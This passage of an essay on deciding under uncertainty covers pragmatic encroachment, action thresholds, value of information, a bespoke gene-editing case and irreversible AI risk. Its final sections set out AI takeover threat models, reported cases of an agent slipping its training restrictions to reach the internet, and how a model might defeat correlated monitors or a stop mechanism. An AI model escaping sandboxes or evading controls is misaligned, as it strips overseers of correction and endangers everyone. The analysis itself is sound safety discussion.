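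They do not claim that the stakes are evidence. Needing the train to stop at Foxboro does not make it any more or less likely to stop there. They also admit that the two stories are not enough to prove their point, so they argue from the connection between knowing and acting. If a person knows a claim, and knows that a certain act is best if the claim is true, then they know that the act is best, and it is rational for them to do it. So if it is not rational for them to do it, they don't know the claim. The sailor knows that if the tablets work, he would be better off leaving the inhaler behind, because his hands would stop shaking. But it would be irrational to accept a 5 per cent chance of death for that, so he does not know that the tablets work. At home, the same argument gives no reason to deny that he knows it.

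Jason Stanley has defended a similar view of knowledge, using cases about whether a bank will be open on Saturday. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fantl and McGrath's later book *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* sets out a stronger principle, that if you know something, it is warranted enough to justify you in doing anything.

This view seems the most favourable to someone who argues from the low stakes of trying. But on this view low stakes cannot provide knowledge, even though high stakes can take it away, because Fantl and McGrath state only a necessary condition for knowing something. Nobody knows that a coin will land heads just because nothing depends on it. One month of unblinded tablets would have raised the man's probability only from 50 to 60 per cent, and the low price would not turn that into knowledge. The condition also applies to everything he might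 do with the claim. He may know that the tablets work while he is choosing what to buy, then stop knowing it when he decides to go to sea, without having learned anything new about them.

Many philosophers find that consequence hard to accept and hold that the stakes affect only what it is reasonable to do. Evidentialists, or purists, think that justification depends on evidence alone. Fantl and McGrath discuss two of their replies. Richard Foley distinguishes a belief that is rational, given the aim of having accurate beliefs now, from one that is responsible, given everything else the person cares about. Only the standards for responsible belief rise with the importance of the issue. Keith Lehrer thinks that the traveller whose career is at stake may know that the train stops at Foxboro, but that it might be inappropriate for her to say so.

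Another reply distinguishes confidence from outright belief. *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* argues that to believe a claim outright, a person must at least be confident enough to be willing to act as if it were true. How much confidence that takes depends on the situation. The sailor is not willing to leave the inhaler behind, so he does not believe outright that the tablets work, even if he is exactly as confident as he was at home. Golovko (2025) also argues, in *Weatherson's Example, Pragmatic Encroachment, and Epistemic Basing Relation*, that the example from Fantl and McGrath fails to refute evidentialism.

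David Owens raised a problem for the purists too. If the consequences of error have no influence, it is hard to explain from evidence alone why 95 per cent, 99 per cent or any other figure should be enough for justified belief. Fantl and McGrath think this is a good question but that Owens has not answered it either, because he does not explain how much evidence a given need requires. A purist can also avoid the question, as Jeffrey did, by working only with probabilities.

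This dispute matters less than one might expect to a person deciding whether to rely on a remedy. Both sides agree that the probability is the same in the two versions of the asthma case and that the man should pack the inhaler. They disagree about whether the word "know" describes the evidence alone or the evidence together with what the person can safely do with it.

### Telling other people

When a scientist asserts that something is true, people treat the statement as authoritative, and some of them will come to harm if it is wrong. Douglas uses this to argue against the idea that scientists should leave consequences to others. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument but thinks his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments. She bases this on the form in which advisers have to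 communicate their results and on the difference between private and public decisions.

A patient who writes online about a successful trial has less authority than a scientist, but he doesn't know who will rely on his claim either, just as Jeffrey's scientist does not know whether the vaccine is for a monkey or a child. If the man with asthma posts "these tablets control asthma", his readers may include someone about to go to sea, who could die of a mistake that would have cost the writer $600. His result is also much weaker evidence for this general claim than for the claim that the tablets control his own asthma. He would do better to report that he compared the tablets with a placebo in five blinded pairs and did better on the tablets in every pair, though one of the differences was doubtful. Readers could then take their own situation into account.

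### Disagreeing with a doctor

A person can try a treatment without disagreeing with a doctor about whether it works. The break-even probability for the light bulbs was 12 per cent, so a doctor who thought they had a 15 per cent chance of helping and a husband who thought they had a 60 per cent chance would both have hung them. Being right to try them therefore does not show whose estimate was better.

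The low price of the man's tablets doesn't support the claim after the trial either, because they would have been just as cheap to try if they had lost every pair. Any grounds he now has to disagree with his doctor come from the five blinded wins, which should change the doctor's mind too. A doctor who had given the tablets a 10 per cent chance of working should now give them 68 per cent.

In unusual cases, a low cost of error is itself evidence. Fantl and McGrath allow for this when a person has special background information. A money-back guarantee makes a purchase less risky, and it is also a sign that the seller expects few customers to ask for refunds. In medicine, a low cost of error is often evidence against a treatment. Some remedies are safe because they contain nothing that acts on the body, and a remedy that is safe for that reason is less likely to work.

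People make the same mistake in reverse when they treat caution as disbelief. The sailor who packs his inhaler still thinks the tablets very probably work. Similarly, a doctor may agree that a treatment would probably help a patient, but refuse to recommend it because of what would happen to the others if it did not. The patient may assume the doctor thinks the treatment is useless, and may feel vindicated if it helps.

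## Combining evidence and cost in one decision

The doctor and the husband would both hang the bulbs because each gives them a better chance than the break-even probability of 12 per cent. That figure, the action threshold, combines evidence and the cost of error in a single decision. To derive it, call the probability that the claim is true *p*, the gain from acting if it is true *B*, and the loss from acting if it is false *L*. Not acting is worth zero. The expected value of acting is then

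*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so it makes sense to act when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

*B* is what remains of the gain after paying for the thing. With the earlier figures, relief worth $5,000 for an outlay of $600 gives a *B* of $4,400 and an *L* of $600, and 600/5,000 is 12 per cent. The same condition in odds is

prior odds × likelihood ratio > *L* / *B*

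The evidence appears only on the left side and the cost of error only on the right. When that cost is low, the right side is small, so weak evidence is enough.

### Bulbs, an air filter and an injection

Three invented decisions show how much depends on *L* and on how the person gets the evidence. In each, the person starts with a prior of 20 per cent. Any trial uses paired periods under the earlier assumptions, so each win multiplies the odds by 1.8 and each loss by 0.2.

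Suppose now that the light bulbs last several winters, so that relief is worth $12,600 in all. Then *L* is $600, *B* is $12,000 and the threshold is just under 5 per cent. At a probability of 20 per cent, buying them has an expected value of 0.2 × $12,000 − 0.8 × $600, or $1,920. It is therefore right to try them before there is any evidence, and they can't be tested first because the only way to test them is to buy them.

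A woman with a severe allergy wonders whether filtered air would cure it. Rebuilding her home's ventilation would cost $60,000, and a cure would be worth $72,000 to her. So *L* is $60,000, *B* is $12,000, and the threshold is 83 per cent, or odds of 5 to 1. If the chance of a cure is 20 per cent, she would lose $45,600 on average by rebuilding. But she can rent a portable filter cheaply and ask a friend to fit a working cartridge and an identical-looking empty one in random order.

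If the working cartridge wins all five pairs, her probability rises to 82.5 per cent, just below the level at which she would rebuild. A five-pair trial is therefore worth nothing to her, because no result could change her decision. Six wins out of six would raise her probability to 89 per cent, and rebuilding would then have an expected value of about $4,400.

The value of information is the expected gain from learning a test result before choosing. For the six-pair trial, it comes from two possibilities:

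- Filtered air works (20 per cent) and wins all six pairs (53.1 per cent). This happens 10.6 per cent of the time and gains her $12,000, which contributes $1,275.
- Filtered air does nothing (80 per cent) but wins all six pairs by luck (1.6 per cent). This happens 1.25 per cent of the time and loses her $60,000, which takes away $750.

After any other result she leaves the house alone. She should pay no more for the trial than the difference, about $525. Even a perfect test would be worth only $2,400, because it would have a 20 per cent chance of leading to a gain of $12,000. She can also stop at the first loss, because five wins out of six would leave her at 49 per cent, which is too low to go ahead. If filtered air does nothing, she will stop after two pairs on average.

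If an effective treatment wins only 70 per cent of pairs instead of 90, six straight wins raise her confidence to 65 per cent, and she would need nine in a row.

Doctors face the same choice when a test has a price or a risk. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only between them. If the woman's six-pair trial costs her $200 in rent and trouble, her two thresholds are about 16 and 99 per cent. The range is wide because $200 is small beside the $60,000 that a mistake would cost. The upper figure assumes that she combines the result with her prior, so if she were already nearly sure that filtered air works, she would rebuild unless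 the working cartridge lost at least three of the six pairs. If she demanded six wins however sure she was, the upper threshold would be only about 91 per cent.

A man considers a $60,000 course of injections for the same allergy. His *L* and *B* are the same as hers, and six blinded wins would take him to the same 89 per cent. But he can test the drug only by injecting it, and the test doses carry a 1 per cent chance of a permanent injury that he values at $1,000,000. That risk has an expected cost of $10,000, about 19 times what the trial is worth and four times what a perfect test would be worth.

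| Decision | *L* | *B* | Threshold | Value of six-pair trial | Expected harm from the trial | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulbs | $600 | $12,000 | 5% | – | – | Buy them at once |
| Air filter | $60,000 | $12,000 | 83% | $525 | None | Run the trial, rebuild after six wins |
| Injection | $60,000 | $12,000 | 83% | $525 | $10,000 | Do not run the trial |

The woman learns whether filtered air works before she risks the $60,000, but the man has to risk permanent injury to learn anything. Better blinding or more pairs would not help him. The trial would be worthwhile only if its risk of injury were below about 1 in 1,900. By the rule of three, about 5,700 people would have to go through the same trial unharmed to show that. In practice, he would have to rely on other people's results.

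### Why free evidence never hurts, and when it is not free

The man is right to refuse evidence, though this seems to conflict with the British statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

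The proof is short. Take the option that looks best now and imagine sticking to it whatever the evidence turns out to be. Its value will look higher after some results and lower after others, but the average, weighted by how likely each result is, equals its value now, just as the average posterior equals the prior. Once the result is in, though, the person doesn't have to stick to that option. They will switch if another has become better, so after every result they do at least as well as by sticking. On average they therefore do at least as well as they would without the evidence, and they do strictly better if some possible result would make them switch. In symbols, with *e* for a result and *a* for an option,

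Σ P(*e*) × max over *a* of EV(*a* given *e*) ≥ max over *a* of EV(*a*)

If the woman with the allergy sticks, she leaves the house as it is, which is worth zero whatever the result. The chance of six wins is 11.9 per cent, and switching is then worth $4,423. Multiplying the two gives $525 again.

The theorem applies only if collecting the evidence takes no money or time, causes no pain or danger, and doesn't change the thing the decision is about. The injections are dangerous, so the man has to subtract $10,000 from whatever the evidence is worth. A patient who watches anxiously for side effects may bring them on, as the statin patients did while taking the placebo, which would violate the last condition.

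People also have to respond to the evidence correctly. Suppose the woman runs only three pairs and rebuilds her ventilation if the filter wins at least two. A useless filter would pass that test half the time, and running the trial would lose her about $21,700 on average, even though the trial itself is free. Someone who knows they get carried away by good results should decide beforehand how many wins to require.

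Some philosophers think a person with little evidence should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result then fails under the plausible rules for making decisions with such ranges. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed, and a claim is so obscure to you that its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. You can bet on the coin, winning $3 if it landed heads and losing $1 if it landed tails, which is a good bet at 50 per cent. A friend who knows the truth about both then tells you either that "the coin landed heads" and the claim are both true or both false, or that only one of them is true. Either way, your probability for heads now also ranges from 0 to 1. If you judge bets by the worst probability in the range, you will refuse a bet you would have accepted before. A person who uses single probabilities and Bayes' rule never has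 this problem.

### Waiting to learn before an irreversible choice

Sometimes evidence will arrive if a person waits. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this adds value to choices that keep options open, and Claude Henry independently reached the same result that year. They were considering decisions such as whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore.

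Suppose a company could flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam. If demand for electricity grows, the dam will be worth $10 million more than the valley, and if it doesn't, $10 million less. The company puts the chance of growth at 60 per cent. Building now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or $2 million, so it is better than never building. But in a year the company will know whether demand has grown. Waiting costs it $1 million in lost sales if demand grows, so waiting and then building only if demand has grown is worth 0.6 × 9, or $5.4 million. A company that compares only "build now" with "never build" misses this better option. Arrow and Fisher concluded that such comparisons lead to too much irreversible development.

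A small change to the threshold formula allows for this. Let *D* be what a delay costs if the claim turns out to be true, and assume that waiting settles the question. Acting now is better than waiting only if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *p*(*B* − *D*), which simplifies to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *D*)

The cost of delay, *D*, replaces the gain, *B*, in the formula. For the dam, this raises the threshold from 50 per cent to 91 per cent. If a delay would forfeit the whole gain, *D* equals *B* and the formula is the same as the ordinary one.

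The argument favours waiting only if the person expects to learn something in the meantime without acting. If the company could discover the demand for its electricity only by selling some, it would learn nothing by waiting a year, and a small, removable plant would be better. Waiting must also be the choice that the person can reverse, and it was not for Dana Lewis, who might have died in her sleep before a company sold a system like hers.

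### When a loss ends all further choices

Each of these calculations assigns a dollar value to the bad outcome, so a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. If the information from a dangerous trial were worth $50,000 to the man instead of $525, it would exceed the $10,000 expected cost of the danger, and by this calculation he should go ahead. If the injury were fatal and he accepted the same offer every month, he would have an even chance of dying within six years.

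Critics of expected value think this exposes a fault in it. They usually cite a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A gambler who bets everything on heads each time, at even odds, multiplies the stake on average by 1.2 per toss and by 38 over 20 tosses. But one tail leaves the gambler with nothing, so about one gambler in 27,000 tosses 20 heads in a row and wins a vast fortune, while the rest lose everything. A single person gets only one such run of tosses. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out which fixed fraction of one's money to bet each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. For this coin it is 20 per cent, and a gambler with a typical run of 12 heads and 8 tails ends up with about 1.5 times the starting money.

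Defenders of maximising expected value reply that the gambler's mistake is to count every dollar as equally valuable. Someone who cares more about the first thousand dollars than the last would not bet everything, and maximising the expected value of money to that person gives sensible advice. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for years that Kelly's fraction is right only for people with one particular attitude to money. Defenders also say that when a loss ends all further choices, its size should include everything the person could have gained later. The man who meets a good offer every month would lose all the later offers by dying, so $1,000,000 may be far too low a figure for his death.

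That reply meets part of the criticism, but it doesn't settle whether every loss can be given a finite value. Nassim Taleb and colleagues have argued that people should not weigh a harm against benefits at all when it would be total and irreversible. Such a strict rule is difficult to apply because doing nothing also carries some risk. A parent who refused to accept any chance of a child's death could not drive the child to hospital. For a small risk taken once, the two sides give nearly the same advice, since most people accept such risks for modest benefits. They disagree most when the risk recurs or when the loss would make recovery impossible.

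### Editing the genes of one infant

In 2025 American doctors had to make a decision of this kind for a baby known as K.J. He was born with CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver lacks a working enzyme for clearing ammonia, a poison the body makes when it breaks down protein. According to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, about half of the babies who develop the disease as newborns die in early infancy despite treatment with a low-protein diet, drugs that remove nitrogen, dialysis and eventually a liver transplant. Survivors may have permanent brain damage. The doctors made K.J. a base editor, a molecule that changes a single letter of DNA, to correct his particular mutation, and packed it in fatty particles that carry it to the liver. According to Katten's *Unlocking Bespoke Product Approvals*, the FDA took one week to allow its use, and K.J. received three doses.

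The treatment was for one person, but the doctors could not have run an n-of-1 trial, because an edit to DNA doesn't wash out. An edit in the wrong place would be just as permanent. As with the injections, the doctors could test the drug on K.J. only by giving it to him.

The difference is that he was already in danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful edit cuts a baby's risk of death from 50 to 10 per cent, and that the treatment itself adds 5 percentage points of risk whether or not it works. The gain from success is then 35 points, the loss from failure is 5, and the threshold is 12.5 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the baby's risk without the edit. If good care had already reduced that risk to 20 per cent, the gain would be only 5 points and the threshold 50 per cent. Waiting for better evidence was also dangerous, because each ammonia crisis could injure his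 brain.

The doctors collected what evidence they could without exposing him to the treatment. They tested the editor in cells and in mice that carried his mutation, and checked its safety in monkeys. They then started him on a low dose. In the weeks after treatment he could eat more protein and needed half as much of the nitrogen-removing drug, and the doctors reported no serious side effects. They did not take a liver sample to confirm the edit, because that would also have been risky.

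The strength of one such improvement as evidence depends on what would have happened without the drug. If only 2 per cent of similar untreated babies would improve as much in the same period, and 80 per cent would if the edit worked, the likelihood ratio is 40, higher than the 34 for six blinded wins out of six. Records of how the disease usually develops, its natural history, thus take the place of the placebo periods. But if 20 per cent would have improved anyway, the ratio is only 4. K.J.'s doctors also knew that he had received the drug when they decided how much protein and medicine to give him.

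The FDA later proposed general rules for treatments like this. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, and Martin Makary, then head of the agency, described a "plausible mechanism pathway" in a medical journal, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*. In February 2026 the agency issued non-binding draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, for treatments that developers can test in only a few patients. Under the guidance's five criteria, developers should identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the treatment acts on it, use good natural-history data on untreated patients, and confirm that the drug reached or edited its target. For full approval, patients should also improve clinically, or on a biological marker that reliably predicts such improvement.

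When the cause of a disease is known and a treatment acts on it, the prior probability that the treatment will help is higher, so a few favourable results can raise that probability above a high threshold. But a treatment with a plausible mechanism can still do harm. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths, until a randomised trial found that the patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. Correcting the mutation that causes a disease is more direct than suppressing a warning sign, but a gene editor can still cut or change DNA elsewhere.

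Natural-history data can be a weak point too, because the guidance relies heavily on them as the outside comparison (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026), and a disease with a handful of known patients may have hardly any. The epidemiologists' society ISPE (2026) complained that the draft doesn't make clear whether developers may compare patients with their own past or must use data on a wider population. Comparing patients with their own past brings back the problem of regression to the mean. Under the 2025 proposal, the data would have to be strong enough to rule it out (Arnold & Porter, *FDA's New "Plausible Mechanism Pathway" and Other Initiatives To Expedite Approval*, 2025).

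The proposal also required success in successive patients, each with a different custom-made treatment. A second child's recovery is evidence that the method works when the same kind of editor and delivery is used with a new target, though it adds little to what doctors know about K.J. The FDA wants to use that evidence for people who have not yet been treated. Once a product is approved, a well-supported mechanism could justify adding versions for mutations that no patient in the trial had.

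In October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on applying for approval of these products and managing them afterwards. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, it would let developers test several versions under one investigational application. Jensen (2026) describes the aim in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* as a framework for therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease.

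Small numbers of patients limit the evidence on safety much more than the evidence on benefit. A dramatic improvement can stand out in one child, but ten children treated without serious harm would still be compatible with a 26 per cent risk of serious harm for each child. Developers would have to keep collecting data after approval, which Arnold & Porter expect to be a significant part of the pathway. If an edit in the wrong place causes cancer ten years later, families who are still deciding could learn of it from those data, but the edit could not be undone in the children who already have it.

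## Irreversible AI outcomes and the loss of a limited downside

When a gene edit goes wrong, it harms the child who received it, and doctors can treat the next child differently. Some researchers fear that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, could go wrong in a way that nobody could correct afterwards. If its goals conflicted with human survival or freedom, it might kill everyone or take control permanently. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to give AI systems the goals that people intend, which is known as alignment.

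People deciding whether to build such a system can mistake a dangerous one for safe and build it, or mistake a safe one for dangerous and hold it back.

| | Building a dangerous system | Holding back a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Possibly every life, or human control of the future | Time, money, scientific progress and medical cures |
| Is the loss limited? | No | For humanity, yes, because life goes on as it would have without the system. For a dying patient, no |
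| Can anyone correct it later? | Not if the system has taken over | Yes, by building it later, but too late for those who have died |

If pausing AI development is a mistake, the harm may go far beyond lost money, though people who call for a pause often treat the downside as limited.

### The price of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building one to bypass surgery for severe heart disease, rather than making the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will die a little later without it.

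His simplest calculation starts from the average of about 40 years that people alive today have left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that building it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately gives people more expected years than never building it if

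(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the assumption that success would cure ageing. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out the option of building later, which the dam company overlooked too. Bostrom adds it in a second model, in which people die at a constant rate while safety research gradually reduces the risk. He finds that the best delay is under ten years in most cases, and that there is often no reason to wait when the risk is already low.

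Waiting another year to launch an AI makes sense if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who die in the meantime. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Suppose the risk that the AI kills everybody starts at 50 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, the best time is after about four years. If it removes only a hundredth each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of survival from 50 to 50.5 per cent, a proportional gain of 1 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of people die. On these assumptions, it is better to launch at once, even with a 50 per cent risk.

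That last result depends on the constant death rate of 2.5 per cent, at which more than 200 million people would die each year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75 per cent of the population. At the real rate, waiting a year gains more than it loses, even when research is that slow.

Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Counting later generations as well would make extinction a greater loss, and he mentions his own earlier work showing that very long delays could then be worthwhile. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another weakness of the comparison with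 surgery is that a heart patient accepts the risk for himself, while whoever launches a superintelligence accepts it for billions of people, including those who would rather keep their 40 years.

Bostrom is right that delay does irreversible harm, because nobody can cure a patient who has already died. But the harm from any fixed delay has an upper limit. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day, a one-year delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths. That delay would save more of the people now alive than it would lose if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A government can also reconsider each year whether to keep waiting. Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

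### An error that destroyed the means of repair

Yudkowsky thinks humanity gets only one try at superintelligence. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he illustrates this with cases from space engineering and war.

NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Nobody could repair it there, so engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to correct the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

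Yudkowsky argues that the radio link let the engineers repair many faults, but the lander was still on Mars, so any fault in the link itself left them as unable to make repairs as if they had no link. He compares this to an aeroplane, which keeps its full weight while its wings hold it up.

An AI company could have a good record of correcting its mistakes and still be at risk of making one it cannot correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company makes 20 serious mistakes a year, and each has a one in a thousand chance of disabling its means of correction. After ten years and 200 mistakes, there is an 18 per cent chance that it has made an uncorrectable one. Until that happens, it will have corrected every mistake it made.

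Yudkowsky uses France in 1940 to explain what he calls ruin, a term taken from the gambler who bets everything. From 1929 the French built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along their borders. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days to cross it, enough time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed too quickly for that, and France fell. The French had fought many battles and could learn from each, but they could not use what they learned from losing the war to fight it again.

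He imagines French officials objecting beforehand that they would get many tries, since one dead soldier does not lose a war. He calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole project is recoverable because many of its parts are. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but once its money and its investors' patience run out, it has no second chance to succeed.

These cases show that a project can fail irreversibly even though people correct errors in it every day, but they don't establish how likely AI development is to fail that way. None of these failures was as final as the outcome he fears. NASA sent other spacecraft to Mars, and undefeated allies freed France, but no allies would be left if everyone lost to an AI.

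Some people propose building several superintelligences so that the rest can stop any that goes wrong. Yudkowsky replies that if this plan fails, everyone is still dead and nobody can try another. That is correct, but a plan can make failure less likely even if the failure would still be irreversible. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs to know both how likely failure is and whether anyone could recover from it.

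### When an AI could take over if it tried

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, separates these two questions. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could contain deadly poison. A drinker who was wrong about the water would learn nothing useful, but it is almost certainly safe, so they have no reason to worry. Engineers also sometimes succeed at difficult tasks on the first try, as with the Moon landing, usually because they have learned enough from safer work. Carlsmith thinks the worry about AI is partly that safer work may not teach people enough.

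Carlsmith then defines the first critical try with AI as the first moment when an AI system has a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. Before then, people are safe even from a system with bad goals, because any such attempt would fail. Afterward, their safety depends on what the system chooses to do. People might not notice when this moment arrives. He describes four ways in which AI systems could have the advantage.

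| Type | How humans would lose control | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI takes over without help from others | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to take over together | Relying less on AIs to guard other AIs, and cutting off secret communication between them |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Little that is reliable, since cutting off communication is not enough |
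| Long-term correlation | AIs seek power separately over a longer period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks the world should try never to let a single AI reach the unilateral kind. Spreading power widely and improving defences could prevent it, though a system that copies or improves itself very fast would make this hard.

The ways people would prevent a takeover by one AI make a coordinated takeover harder to prevent. A country may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and a company may need a second AI to supervise an assistant that no human can follow. Each additional AI guard makes it less likely that one AI can win alone, but together the guards may come to hold most of the power. If they can communicate and agree, they have the advantage as a group. Carlsmith mentions some partial remedies, such as tools that do not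 pursue goals of their own, software that humans can verify, and communication channels that humans can monitor. He expects these to be hard to maintain with systems much more capable than people.

AIs that never communicate could still act at about the same time. A war might make seizing power easier for all of them. One AI's attempt might lead others to join in, either to share the gains or because they expect humans to tighten controls afterwards. But if one AI escapes and another tries to escape six months later, people may have time to regain control in between.

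Carlsmith doesn't estimate how likely any AI is to want power, and the first critical try he describes could pass without harm. But his analysis shows when the limit on the loss disappears. The woman who tested hormones on herself could rely on blood tests, and statin patients on other people's safety trials, so their losses were limited even if they were wrong about whether the treatment worked. A weak AI likewise can do only limited damage, however wrong people are about its goals. When an AI could take over, the loss is limited only if people are right that its goals are safe.

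### The case that AI errors are correctable

Critics find the phrase "one try" ambiguous. If it means that everyone will die unless the first general AI system is aligned, the claim is already false, since people have used fairly general systems for years. If it means that nobody could withdraw AI once the whole economy relies on it, that may be true, but it is also true of electricity. The dangerous system might then be better described as the last of many tries, which developers would approach with experience from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky answers that he means the whole effort, including the many earlier systems, just as the war of 1940 included many battles. Carlsmith's definition avoids the ambiguity by referring to a particular change in what AI systems could do.

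In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools, and they think people can keep control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They think restricting powerful AI to a few developers would reduce that resilience. In their view, most of the danger lies in accidents and misuse that people can correct, so drastic precautions have serious drawbacks and little benefit.

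In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Kraus (2025) gives reasons why even a dangerous AI might not be fatal. Laboratories could protect their models better against theft, and cheap AI monitors could read a suspect system's messages and memory. An AI that tried to take over might face billions of humans and competing AI agents. Visible harm, such as job losses or terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, might lead governments to act before superintelligence exists. Developers could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

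Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a developer can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and that methods that work on these may fail on a stronger one. Kraus replies that they have not shown a clear break between the weaker systems and the stronger ones. If capabilities grow without a sudden jump, developers may be able to adjust their methods as they go. He doesn't conclude that the danger is negligible, and thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

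Gradual progress helps only if small failures come before large ones and people notice the small ones and correct their causes in time. The German advance was gradual too, but France had no time to rebuild its forts between one battalion's arrival and the next. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case if AI systems gain power over decades, because people could then correct one year's mistakes in the years that follow. If companies automate AI research and progress accelerates, much of that time disappears.

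### OpenAI's failed assumption and its new controls

AI companies had some correctable failures in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical.

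A second failure occurred in September, when an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

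A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published while the pause was still in force, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because complex new behaviour appears at each new level of capability.

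Both sides of the dispute can cite the September incident. OpenAI found the error and stopped the run, as people who expect correctable failures would predict. But the company's limit on the possible harm depended on a false assumption, and it learned this from the agent's escape. If the agent could have done serious damage within minutes of reaching the internet, OpenAI might have learned this too late.

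In November OpenAI described new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research it confines models to sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems. When staff begin using a model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour, and after public release it adds protection against misuse. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

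Those 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitor gives the order, so the possible harm also includes whatever the model does before anyone notices a problem. A fast stop protects well against a model that makes an obvious mistake, but much less against one that hides what it is doing or interferes with the stopping mechanism. If the model interfered with that mechanism, OpenAI would be in the position of the Viking engineers, who had a fault in the system they needed for the repair.

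Having several controls helps, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three controls misses one escape attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, all three will miss only one attempt in a million. But a capable model trying to escape would look for a trick that defeats all three at once. If one attempt in 1,000 uses such a trick, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, and adding a fourth control with the same weakness would barely change it.

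### A six-week delay at Anthropic

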